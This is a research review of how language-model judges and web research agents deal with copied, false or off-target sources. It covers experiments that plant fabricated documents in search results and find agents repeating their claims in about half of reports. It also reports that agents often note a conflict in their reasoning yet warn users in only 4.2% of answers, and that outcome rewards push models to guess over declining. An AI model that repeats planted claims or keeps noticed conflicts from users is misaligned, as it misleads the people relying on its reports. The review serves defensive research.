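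Metales and colleagues trained a small model on claims that a judge had accepted, but they didn't test reinforcement learning. They inserted the claims into real news articles and compared showing phi4 every report with showing it only one report from each group of suspected copies. To find reworded copies, a program counted a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers, dates and quotations were missing from an earlier one.

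When another model had reworded the copies, this filter cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 67% to 14%. The share of false claims about invented people that the trained model learned fell from 93% to 26%. The filter also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points with phi4 as judge and by 10 points with Llama 3.2. It did not stop two sources that agreed to publish the same lie without copying each other. It caught only 17% of the real articles that shared a source with another article but had different wording, because journalists usually add details of their own.

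### Weighing sources by how often they are right

A judge could avoid both mistakes by giving each source a weight based on its reliability and counting each evidence root once. Suppose there are two possible limits, 10 and 5, and both are equally likely before anyone looks at the sources. A source that is right with probability *p* then has the weight

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A source's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, because its answer carries no information. If the sources make mistakes independently, a judge can add the weights for each answer and choose the answer with the larger total, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds.

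Suppose that six websites give 10 and are each right 60% of the time, while the regulator gives 5 and is right 90% of the time. Each website has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and the regulator has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

| How the judge counts the websites | Weight for 10 | Weight for 5 | Probability that the limit is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent sources | 6 × 0.405 = 2.43 | 2.20 | 56% |
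| Six copies of one root | 0.405 | 2.20 | 14% |

With five websites, the regulator would win even if the judge treated them as independent, since 5 × 0.405 is 2.03. The sixth copy changes that judge's answer, although it adds no evidence.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers, because independent sources are then unlikely to make the same mistake. With *N* equally likely wrong answers, a source's weight becomes ln(*Np*/(1 − *p*)). For *N* = 10, a website's weight is 2.71 and the regulator's is 4.50, so two independent websites would outweigh the regulator. Mistaking copies for independent sources also does more harm when there are many possible wrong answers, because copies repeat the same wrong number.

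Many real sources are partly independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) analyses a rule that divides the combined weight of *m* related reports by 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Bara shows that the rule is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed, equally correlated errors. Applied to the six websites as an approximation, it reduces their total weight from 2.43 to 0.70 if the correlation is 0.5. A correlation of just over 0.02 is enough for the regulator to outweigh them.

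Bara also proves that no method that sees only the reports can always tell copies from independent confirmation, because the same texts can arise either way. In his experiments, a language model repeatedly extracted information from synthetic documents, and a program combined its reports as if they were independent. As the number of reports per document rose from 1 to 32, the share of the program's estimated ranges containing the true value fell from 94.0% to 26.3%. Two reports from the same original source can still add information if they draw on different parts of it, so discarding all but one can lose evidence.

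Some models come close to weighing sources by track record. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models two sources that supported opposite conclusions. One had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the track records and measured how much the model's choices changed, from 0 points if it ignored the records to 100 if it always followed the better one. In a separate test, they measured the effect of basing the reports on separate original evidence instead of the same evidence.

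| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of exchanging records (points) | Effect of separate roots (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Of the 13 models Zhang and colleagues tested, these six nearly always identified the better record, but some ignored it when they chose an answer. Four smaller models identified it at most 76% of the time. Under the log-odds rule, the source that was right half the time has no weight, so a model should always follow the other one, as GPT-6 Sol did. GPT-6 Sol's low score for separate roots depended on the test. It showed an effect of 42.3 points when Zhang and colleagues compared two messengers who shared one record with two who each had their own.

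Instructions can change how a model weighs sources. Restating the facts about each source raised the effect of swapping the sources' records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Organising those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4 points. These changes barely affected the track-record score of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

### Where reliability estimates come from

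Zhang and colleagues told the models how often each source had been right, but an agent on the web has to estimate this. The most direct way is to check a source's earlier claims against facts established later. This requires many claims, preferably about the same subject, because reliability varies by topic. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although a ranking by type of source would put a newspaper above an individual.

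Agreement with other sources is easier to measure, but copying distorts it. If six websites copy one another, each agrees with the majority on every question, and a regulator that disagrees with them looks unreliable. Weighting sources by these reliability estimates would give the copies even more influence.

Models can also easily judge a source by its publisher's prestige, and those in *Whose Facts Win?* already do. Schuster and colleagues describe this ranking without recommending it. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that companies can capture or lobby institutions and that people with less power are sometimes more credible than the official account. Famous names also don't always persuade model judges. When Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 accepted 55% of the false claims, compared with 90% when the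 outlets were invented.

A publisher's prestige can't settle a conflict between two of its own pages. If the regulator's website still hosts a 2019 notice that gives 10, as well as page C, a weight based on the publisher is 2.20 for both pages. The judge would need information showing that the newer notice replaced the older one.

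## How often do research agents repeat a false source in their reports?

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a few passages and asked for a short answer. A research agent chooses its own searches, can read dozens of pages, and often takes notes that it later turns into a report. This gives it more chances to find a page that exposes an error, but also to lose track of a doubt. In controlled tests, placing a single false document among genuine search results led agents to repeat its claim in about half of their reports.

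### Planting one false document

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, built a test called MisKnow-Agent from 100 report-writing tasks in an existing benchmark. For each task, the model DeepSeek-V4 Pro invented a false conclusion with exact figures and wrote documents supporting it. One task asks how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion is that the chemistry program Gaussian gained a keyword in 2024 that solves the problem, improves accuracy by at least 17.3%, and has won over 92% of research groups in the field.

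For each document, five models with web search had to agree independently that the central claim was false. The researchers also checked all 100 conclusions against authoritative records. When a conclusion depended on something that doesn't exist, they looked for a record complete enough to show its absence, because a failed web search is weak evidence. The final 5,933 documents varied in style and in the authority of their invented publishers.

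Zhu and colleagues added these documents alongside the genuine search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each agent on three models. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it merely quoted or refuted it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro made these judgments and agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

No report reached the false conclusion without a planted document, but 54.7% did on average with one. Planting more documents made little difference. The share was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Copies had a much larger effect on the model judges that Metales and colleagues tested, perhaps because those judges were deciding whether a claim was true, while an agent writing a report needs only one source to cite.

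The next table lists other factors that affected adoption. In these runs, the agents could come across up to three false documents, which were papers from high-authority publishers unless otherwise noted.

| What varied | Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| When the documents appeared | First search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, after the last search 85.5% |
| Position in the search results | Top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |
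| Invented publisher | High authority 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | Paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |

The timing of the false document mattered most. An agent that meets one early can still find pages that contradict it or crowd it out, while an agent that meets one just before writing has no searches left. Part of the gap between later searches and the end may arise because documents in later searches appeared only if they matched a query, while those after the last search always appeared. But documents in the first search always appeared too, and agents adopted their conclusion less than half as often as they did at the end.

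The publisher's authority had a smaller effect than the document's style. Documents from different publishers were equally well written, so only the apparent source differed. The papers were 1,200 to 2,000 words long and the posts at most 300, so some of the papers' influence may come from their length and detail rather than their tone.

An agent can also appear to resist false documents because its searches missed them. Zhu and colleagues separate the two cases by multiplying the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved at least one false document by the share of those tasks in which it adopted the false documents' conclusion.

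| Agent and model | Retrieved a false document | Adopted its conclusion, if retrieved | Adopted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |

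With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker seems much safer than DeerFlow (55% against 76%), but most of the difference comes from searches that never returned a false document. When a search did return one, WebThinker was nearly as likely as DeerFlow to adopt its conclusion.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research. They couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the false documents as local files and left the search on. Its reports adopted the false conclusion in 54% of tasks when the publisher had high authority, 46% with medium and 8% with low. Papers again had the most influence and social media posts the least. Unlike the open-source agents, Gemini adopted the false conclusion more often when there were more false documents, in 27% of tasks with one and 54% with three. A user who supplies a file may seem to endorse it, so these rates may not apply to pages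 that Gemini finds itself.

### A direct false answer against scattered records

In the MisKnow-Agent tasks, the agent was not guaranteed to be able to find the truth. *DRNoise* (2026) ensures that it can, with 100 hand-written tasks whose answers follow from business records. In one task, the agent must find the supplier whose safety certificate was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on schedule. It has to match supplier codes to names, look up when certifications expire, and compare scheduled arrival times with actual ones. The answer is Brindle Components, though no single record states this. Each task has two separate sets of records that lead to the same answer, mixed into a large collection of unrelated documents.

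The researchers ran every task twice. The second time, they added one short document that named a wrong answer, such as a trade publication's review praising Orison Fabrication for meeting both conditions. The deference rate is the share of initially correct answers that changed to the false one the second time. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Deference rate |
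|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The four strong models' accuracy fell by 66 to 88 points. Qwen3-32B's fell by only 7, because it got few answers right to begin with. GPT-5.4 also fell from 70% to 22% in a different agent, MiroFlow, so the result doesn't depend on one program. However, these tasks end in a short answer, so an agent has less room to mention that its sources disagree than it would in a report.

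The false document stated its answer in one sentence, while the model needed several searches to find the right answer in the records. A false page on the web may not have this advantage. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the right answer directly, GPT-5.4 gave 63 correct answers out of 100 with the false document present, up from 12. When they put all the records in the prompt, so that the model didn't have to search, it gave 91 correct answers with the false document and 100 without it.

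### Finding a refutation and using it

An agent can fail because it never finds evidence against the false claim, or because it finds the evidence and repeats the claim anyway. *DRNoise* combines the two in one equation for the probability *d* of giving the false answer:

*d* = (1 − *r*) · *δ*₀ + *r* · *δ*₁

Here *r* is the probability that the agent retrieves a refutation before it stops searching, *δ*₀ is the probability that it gives the false answer if it hasn't retrieved one, and *δ*₁ is the probability that it does so if it has. Suppose an agent retrieves a refutation 30% of the time, and gives the false answer 95% of the time without one and 40% of the time with one. Then *d* = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785. Doubling *r* to 0.6 would lower *d* to 0.62. Leaving *r* at 0.3 but making the agent heed every refutation would lower it only to 0.665. With both improvements, the agent would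 still give the false answer 38% of the time. The researchers didn't estimate these quantities from their data, so the numbers only illustrate the equation.

The paper also models why an agent might stop too soon. Suppose that refuting the claim takes *m* searches and that an agent which has seen a direct answer stops with probability *s* before each one. It then stops before finding the refutation with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*, which is 59% for *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 4. Such an agent could be perfectly accurate when no false document is present and could heed every refutation it found. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops before using up the budget it has.

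GPT-5.4's searches partly fit this account. With the false document present, it searched an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. But it retrieved at least one true record along with the false document in all 100 tasks. It switched to the false answer in 68 tasks, and it had a complete set in only 10 of those. It probably knew more than that last figure suggests, because partial records were often enough. Without the false document, it answered 81 tasks correctly but had a complete set in only 45. Refuting a claim can also take less evidence than finding the right answer, since one late shipment rules out a supplier.

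The researchers read three of the failures closely. In one, the agent stopped after two searches, before it had any record that could settle the question. In another, it searched nine times and still answered Rook Machining, the falsely named supplier, even though it had retrieved records showing that Rook delivered a shipment at 12:06 that was due at 11:30 and that a competitor met both conditions. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate different failures, so they don't indicate how common each kind of failure is.

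### True pages that answer a different question

An agent can also copy a wrong answer from a page that contains no error, as it would in the solvent example if page A gave the limit for industrial wastewater. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, tested how often this happens. They took questions from four benchmarks and had a model change one condition in each that changed the answer. For example, one question asks how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024 (123), and the altered version asks about 2023 (108). The researchers then wrote ten pages answering the altered question and asked the agent the original one. They mixed the ten pages with the ordinary search results and ranked everything by similarity to the agent's query.

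Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 combinations of a model and a benchmark. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained for web research, on the xbench benchmark. Agents gave the neighbouring answer to between 5% and 36% of questions. Six of the drops are clearly larger than zero, but five could be chance because each combination had only 100 questions.

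In the remaining combination, Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, probably because a neighbouring fact can serve as a clue. One question asked for the main character of a video game that a certain company had adapted for another console. The planted pages named the game, *Venture*, and Gemini looked up its main character and answered correctly. It had got this question wrong without the pages.

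On xbench, planted pages appeared in the search results of all 100 traced runs for each model, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 runs and Gemini in 2. A model could also read the answer in a result's short preview without opening the page. Late pages again had more influence than early ones (15% adoption against 9%), but this comparison used one model and 100 questions.

Ten planted pages per question is a lot, and not all of them were true. Annotators checked 40 of the altered questions and could confirm the new answer for 34.

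A strict claim checker could catch this error, because a page about 2023 doesn't support a claim that 108 staff joined in 2024. But it could not catch a report that accurately copies one of MisKnow-Agent's conclusions.

### How closely the planted documents resemble the web

The planted documents all give a complete answer in words close to the question, usually with exact figures. In MisKnow-Agent, even the short preview in the search results contains the false conclusion, so an agent can pick it up without opening the page. Real pages are often vaguer, longer or only partly relevant. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), who test search agents on generated documents in *DeepStress*, warn that such documents may be cleaner and less varied than real search results.

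Their results suggest that false documents are persuasive partly because they are relevant. DR-Tulu, an open research agent with 8 billion parameters, gave wrong answers to 59.1% of questions when every document was relevant but false, and to 33.8% when every document was accurate but irrelevant. Signs of a bad source had less effect on some agents. When Rousseau and colleagues made accurate documents look as if they came from disreputable websites, the small agent Search-R1 answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly, however many documents looked suspect. Its lack of caution did not hurt its accuracy because the documents were true. GPT-5-mini, set to reason at length, became more cautious and used all 100 of its allowed searches in 62.7% of runs, up from 32.0%.

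Many of MisKnow-Agent's false conclusions also involve things that don't exist, such as the Gaussian keyword. An agent that looks for a second opinion on one of these finds nothing, because people don't publish pages denying a keyword they've never heard of. On the real web, a popular false claim usually has both pages that repeat it and pages that debunk it. The rate at which agents adopt false claims there could be higher or lower than in the test, depending on which pages they find.

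Agents also read many sources that are unlike invented research institutes. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, looked at 176 questions on 11 topics, such as investments and medical information. Pages that the public can write or edit, on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, made up 17% to 23% of the URLs that three open-source agents retrieved and 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports. Posts were the least persuasive style in MisKnow-Agent, and in DRNoise, GPT-5.4's deference rate fell from 84.0% to 54.3% when the false claim appeared as a hedged forum post instead of a trade review. But the same few pages kept turning up, so a mistake on one popular page could reach many reports. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Removing all user-generated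 pages made the reports worse.

All these rates apply to cases where an agent has access to a false document. The share of real reports that repeat a false source also depends on how often agents meet one, which none of these experiments measured. About 1% of the searches that Cattan and colleagues collected involved misinformation. If an agent met a convincing false page for 1 in 100 of its claims and repeated the false information half the time, only 0.5% of its claims would be false for this reason. A report with 50 claims would still have a 22% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) of containing at least one such error, if the errors were independent. Outdated pages were much more common in those searches and could add more errors than false pages do.

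### Rejecting a claim in one task and repeating it in another

All five models that screened the MisKnow-Agent documents judged every one of them false, and three of those models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro) also ran the agents that adopted the documents' conclusions. The verdict was unanimous partly because the researchers sent any document that a model accepted back for rewriting and kept only those that all five rejected. It therefore doesn't show how often the models would catch a false document they met by chance.

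The screening task was also easier. The model had to decide whether one document's central claim was real or fabricated, and it was told to search for the exact figures, distrust the document's own web address, and reject a claim it could not confirm anywhere. An agent writing about catalysts has a different question to answer and many pages to read, and it is not required to check each page this way. The screening models also searched the web, where the planted documents did not exist, while the agents searched a collection that contained them.

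Even when an agent notices a problem, it often doesn't mention it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote live web search results to give a plausible wrong value, such as a former German chancellor as the current one. Fourteen models repeated the wrong value 68.0% of the time on average, and 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, tested on fewer questions, repeated it about half the time. Further searching was of limited use because the researchers had altered the search results themselves, so these rates mostly reflect how willing a model is to trust its memory over a tool.

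Yang and colleagues then examined the reasoning in runs that ended with the wrong value. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning about searches, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user. Across all models, in tests with search and with a code-running tool, only 4.2% of answers that repeated a wrong value contained a warning. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also found that small open models that acknowledged contradictory evidence gave no safer recommendations, though the study's automated judges often disagreed with people.

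### Prompts and second checks

The simplest defence is to instruct the agent to verify. The table shows its effect in four experiments. The rates are not comparable between rows because the tasks and models differ.

| Experiment | Instruction | Share that repeated the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, DeerFlow | Treat claims as unverified until a primary source or independent sources support them | 60–76% → 37–57% |
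| *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 | Check that the retrieved documents support the answer, and keep searching | 84.0% → 69.1% |
| *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 | Check any summary that states an answer against the underlying records | 84.0% → 19.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, six models | Verify conflicting search results with more searches | 75.4% → 70.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | Identify exactly what each piece of evidence supports | 20.7% → 14.3% |

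General advice to verify gave small or moderate improvements. The instruction that helped most described the trap, warning the agent that summaries might state an answer directly and telling it to trust the records instead. The researchers treat it as a test of whether the model can recover, not as a fair test of a defence. The same instruction could cause errors on the open web, where the summary may be right and the records out of date.

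Telling an agent to be suspicious can also make it reject good evidence. When Yang and colleagues told models to compare search results with their own knowledge, the rate at which they adopted wrong values fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but their accuracy when the results were correct also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Labeling the false results as low-reliability reduced adoption by only about 5 percentage points.

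Zhu and colleagues tried a second check after DeerFlow had finished its report. Another agent, running on the same model, lists the claims that matter to the conclusion and searches for evidence for or against each. It keeps the claims that the evidence supports, corrects those that the evidence contradicts, and qualifies or removes the rest. This lowered the rate at which reports adopted false conclusions from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. Adding the instruction to verify lowered it further for two of the models, and the lowest rate was 15%. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 76% without a defence, 57% with the instruction, 58% with the second check and 62% with both.

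The second agent can make the same mistake because it searches the same collection, including the false documents. Suppose a report gives the solvent limit as 10 micrograms per litre. The second agent takes its search words from that claim, so pages containing the number 10 match well, and it may find page A, which the first agent cited, and its copy, page B. It would then mark the claim as supported. To correct the claim, it would have to search for the current limit without assuming the number, or go straight to the regulator's website and find page C.

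## Does reinforcement learning make agents repeat bad sources more often?

Training with an outcome reward seems to make research agents slightly more likely to repeat what a false page says and much less likely to decline to answer. Most of the tendency to repeat false pages exists before this training. No published study appears to have trained an agent with a grounding reward and then tested it on false pages, although one experiment found that such a reward makes a model copy more from whatever it reads.

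### Agents trained on final answers

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) make the closest comparison in *EchoSpec*. They tested Search-R1, an open research agent with 7 billion parameters, against Qwen2.5-7B, the model its developers started from. The developers trained Search-R1 with an outcome reward, which *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes as the usual way to train search agents.

The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages. Each search returned three passages, and an agent could search up to four times. Each of the 1,114 questions takes at least two steps to answer. For example, to find the year that the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business, the agent has to find that Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, and then that Hearst entered publishing in 1887.

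For each question, a language model wrote short passages that gave a wrong answer without evidence. Yang and colleagues added one, three or eight of these passages, each worded differently, to the collection. They left the Wikipedia articles in place, so an agent could still find the right answer. On the Flannery question, where the false answer was 1890, Search-R1 searched once, got three of the false passages, and answered 1890.

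Search-R1 deferred to a false claim 48% of the time when one passage made it and 66% of the time when eight did. Qwen2.5-7B's rates were four to five percentage points lower, so more than nine-tenths of Search-R1's deference with eight passages was there before the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model without that training, did no better than Qwen2.5-7B, deferring 63% of the time with eight passages.

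A gap of four or five points could also be chance. Without false passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered about 200 of the questions correctly and Search-R1 about 290, so the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 4 points. The two models also had different prompts, and only Qwen2.5-7B's allowed it to decline. When Yang and colleagues gave Search-R1 the same prompt and stopped searches from returning any passage twice, the gap was 2 points with one or three echoes and 6 points with eight.

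They also trained three models themselves, using an outcome reward and the same questions for each. The table gives the rates before and after training, from one training run per model. For the last column, the researchers removed the passages containing the answer, so the right response was to decline.

| Model | Deference, one echo | Deference, three echoes | Deference, eight echoes | Declined when the evidence was missing |
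|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.7% → 42.7% | 67.0% → 69.4% | 62.5% → 71.5% | 36.3% → 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% → 35.2% | 57.2% → 59.5% | 58.8% → 67.7% | 49.2% → 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3% → 33.8% | 67.5% → 61.3% | 70.0% → 66.7% | 5.0% → 2.8% |

With eight echoes, training raised deference by 9 points in both Qwen models but lowered it by 3 points in Llama. With one echo, it lowered deference in two of the three models. Yang and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards amplify deference, which fits the Qwen results with eight echoes but not the Llama results. They attribute this to ordinary training collections, where the first passage that gives an answer is usually right, so an agent gains nothing by reading further.

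### Why outcome rewards discourage declining

The drop in abstention is much larger and follows directly from the reward. In three other training runs, Qwen2.5-7B went from declining 47% of questions when the evidence was missing to declining between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps. A wrong answer and a refusal both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than declining.

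Suppose a model trained with GRPO gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It attempts a question eight times, declining seven times and guessing correctly once. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal gets −0.38. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are 0, so a refusal never gets a positive advantage.

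Before training, though, the models weren't very good at choosing which questions to decline. All the models Yang and colleagues tested declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there, so Qwen2.5-7B was also declining many questions it could have answered. Llama rarely declined anything, so its rate could not fall much.

The prompt also affected how often Search-R1 declined to answer when evidence was missing, which was 0.2% of the time with its original prompt and 36.6% with a prompt that allowed it to decline. With the second prompt, it also declined 30.2% of the questions whose evidence was still there. Training had not removed its ability to decline, but it declined even less selectively than Qwen2.5-7B.

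### Stopping before the evidence

Yang and colleagues attribute most of the deference to the search. The next table shows results after they added eight echoes, for questions the agent had answered correctly without false passages. It splits the runs by whether the agent retrieved the original source, the Wikipedia passage containing the answer.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B after outcome training |
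|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the original source | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| Gave the false answer after retrieving it | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Gave the false answer without retrieving it | 69.7% | 81.9% |

When an agent had the source, it usually kept the right answer, and adding echoes did not consistently make this less likely. But more echoes made the source harder to find. Qwen2.5-7B retrieved it in 52.6% of runs with one echo and 20.1% with eight, because the echoes filled the top results and the agent stopped once it had an answer. Search-R1's searches per question fell from 2.49 to about 1.9 with eight echoes, whether the echoes were true or false.

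*DRNoise* gives the deference rate as *d* = (1 − *r*) · *δ*₀ + *r* · *δ*₁, where *r* is the chance that the agent retrieves the source, and *δ*₀ and *δ*₁ are the rates at which it gives the false answer without and with that source. Deference was 61.9% before training and 66.9% after. If training had changed only *r*, deference would have fallen to 57.6%. Training made the agent better at searching, but the rise in *δ*₀ more than offset this gain. The loss of abstention probably explains much of that rise, since an agent that finds only echoes of the false answer and no longer declines to answer will tend to repeat them.

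One weakness of comparing runs with and without the source is that agents may find it more often on easier questions. Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test by forcing Search-R1 to search at least three times. With one echo, its deference rate halved, from 40.3% to 20.2%. With eight echoes, the rate fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%, even though the agent found the source about twice as often. Raising the search limit from four to eight without forcing extra searches made little difference, because the agent still stopped after about two.

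Extra searches can fail because the agent looks for confirmation. One question was who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile. The answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the echoes gave the name of his twin brother, Tim, who also plays in her band. Search-R1's second search was "Tim Hanseroth". It found that he writes songs for Carlile and answered "Tim Hanseroth".

Agents also stop searching early when there are no false pages. In *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which Search-R1 had to identify a Catholic university, assumed the University of Pennsylvania was one, and stopped. They trained a model to review its finished search and continue if something was missing. It averaged 42.9% accuracy on ten question sets, compared with 34.2% for an agent trained on the same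 data with Search-R1's method.

### Do narrow rewards make brittle agents?

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau and colleagues replaced the search engine with a language model that writes one document of about 100 words for each query. They set separate probabilities that a document looks trustworthy, is relevant to the query, and has its facts right, testing each at 0%, 50% and 100% while keeping the other two at 100%. They ran 12 systems on 400 questions, half from HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia, and half from the much harder BrowseComp-Plus.

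The next table gives results when every document was accurate and when every document was false. Search-R1 and SpiqaDR learned from narrow rewards based mainly on matching a reference answer. DR-Tulu learned to write long reports with citations, using rewards based on rubrics (lists of criteria). "Low" and "high" refer to how much GPT-5-mini reasons before it answers.

| System | Right, accurate documents | Right, false documents | Wrong, false documents | No answer, false documents |
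|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (7B) | 80.2% | 10.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% |
| SpiqaDR (3B) | 61.0% | 4.8% | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| DR-Tulu (8B) | 59.8% | 11.1% | 59.1% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, low | 71.0% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, high | 63.2% | 24.2% | 8.2% | 67.5% |

The last column combines different behaviours. GPT-5-mini at low effort declined to answer, and at high effort it mostly used up its 100 searches. DR-Tulu never declined, and nearly all its missing answers came from runs that ended without an answer in the required format. Its lower error rate is therefore not a sign of caution.

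Rousseau and colleagues suggest that narrow rewards tend to produce brittle agents, and that the scale and variety of GPT training make those models more robust. But the systems also differ in how well they answer questions without search. GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 65.5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without it, compared with 32.0% for Search-R1 and 18.5% for DR-Tulu. No system got more than 2% on BrowseComp-Plus. With false documents, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, presumably from memory.

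Size is another difference. Rousseau and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models without search training, using a score that gives credit for right answers. When none of the documents are usable, it also gives full credit for declining or running out of searches. The table shows the average score over three conditions, in which the documents were all false, all irrelevant, or all from apparently disreputable sites.

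| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.44 |
| SpiqaDR (3B) | 0.48 |
| AutoRefine (3B) | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42 |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 0.37 |
| DR-Tulu (8B) | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 |
| GPT-5-mini, low | 0.90 |

SpiqaDR gives the cleanest before-and-after comparison, because its developers trained it from the Qwen2.5-3B model in the first row. Its narrow reward combined retrieval of the right papers, similarity to a reference answer, and correct format, yet its score rose slightly. Search-R1 scored 5 points lower than the untrained model of its size. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters added 24 points, mostly because the larger model declined or ran out of searches more often. DR-Tulu's rubrics were the broadest reward among these open agents, but it scored lower than Search-R1. These results don't support a general rule that narrower rewards make agents more brittle, but they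 can't rule one out either, because Rousseau and colleagues didn't test DR-Tulu's starting model, and nobody outside OpenAI can train GPT-5-mini with a different reward.

The condition in which half the documents were false gives a better idea of what the narrowly trained agents lack. An agent that relied on a single document for each answer would score about halfway between its results with all accurate and all false documents. SpiqaDR scored 33.5% against a halfway point of 32.9%, and AutoRefine scored 36.0% against 37.0%. Search-R1 did somewhat better than its halfway point (51.0% against 45.4%), and GPT-5-mini at medium effort did much better (68.2% against 55.8%). The accurate documents agreed with one another and the false ones did not, so an agent could find the right answer by searching several times and comparing the results. SpiqaDR and AutoRefine show no sign of having done this.

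### Rewards for supported claims

Almost all of this evidence concerns agents whose rewards depend on the final answer. A grounding reward, which requires support for every claim, could have a different effect. The agent might search longer and find the page that exposes an error, or it might stop at the first page that gives an answer and copy it carefully, since that already earns the full reward.

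An experiment that used no false pages favours the second possibility. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.5-9B to write answers from supplied passages, rewarding it for the share of its sentences that were supported. The table shows the change, along with two variants meant to prevent side effects. One penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and the other penalises copying.

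| | Before training | Support reward | With penalty for change | With penalty for copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences supported | 87.1% | 98.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| Words copied from the passages | 38.8% | 72.8% | 39.2% | 11.8% |
| Length in words | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 36.9 |
| Answers that declined | 6.1% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 64.5% |
| Match with reference answers | 45.5% | 27.6% | 41.8% | 20.2% |

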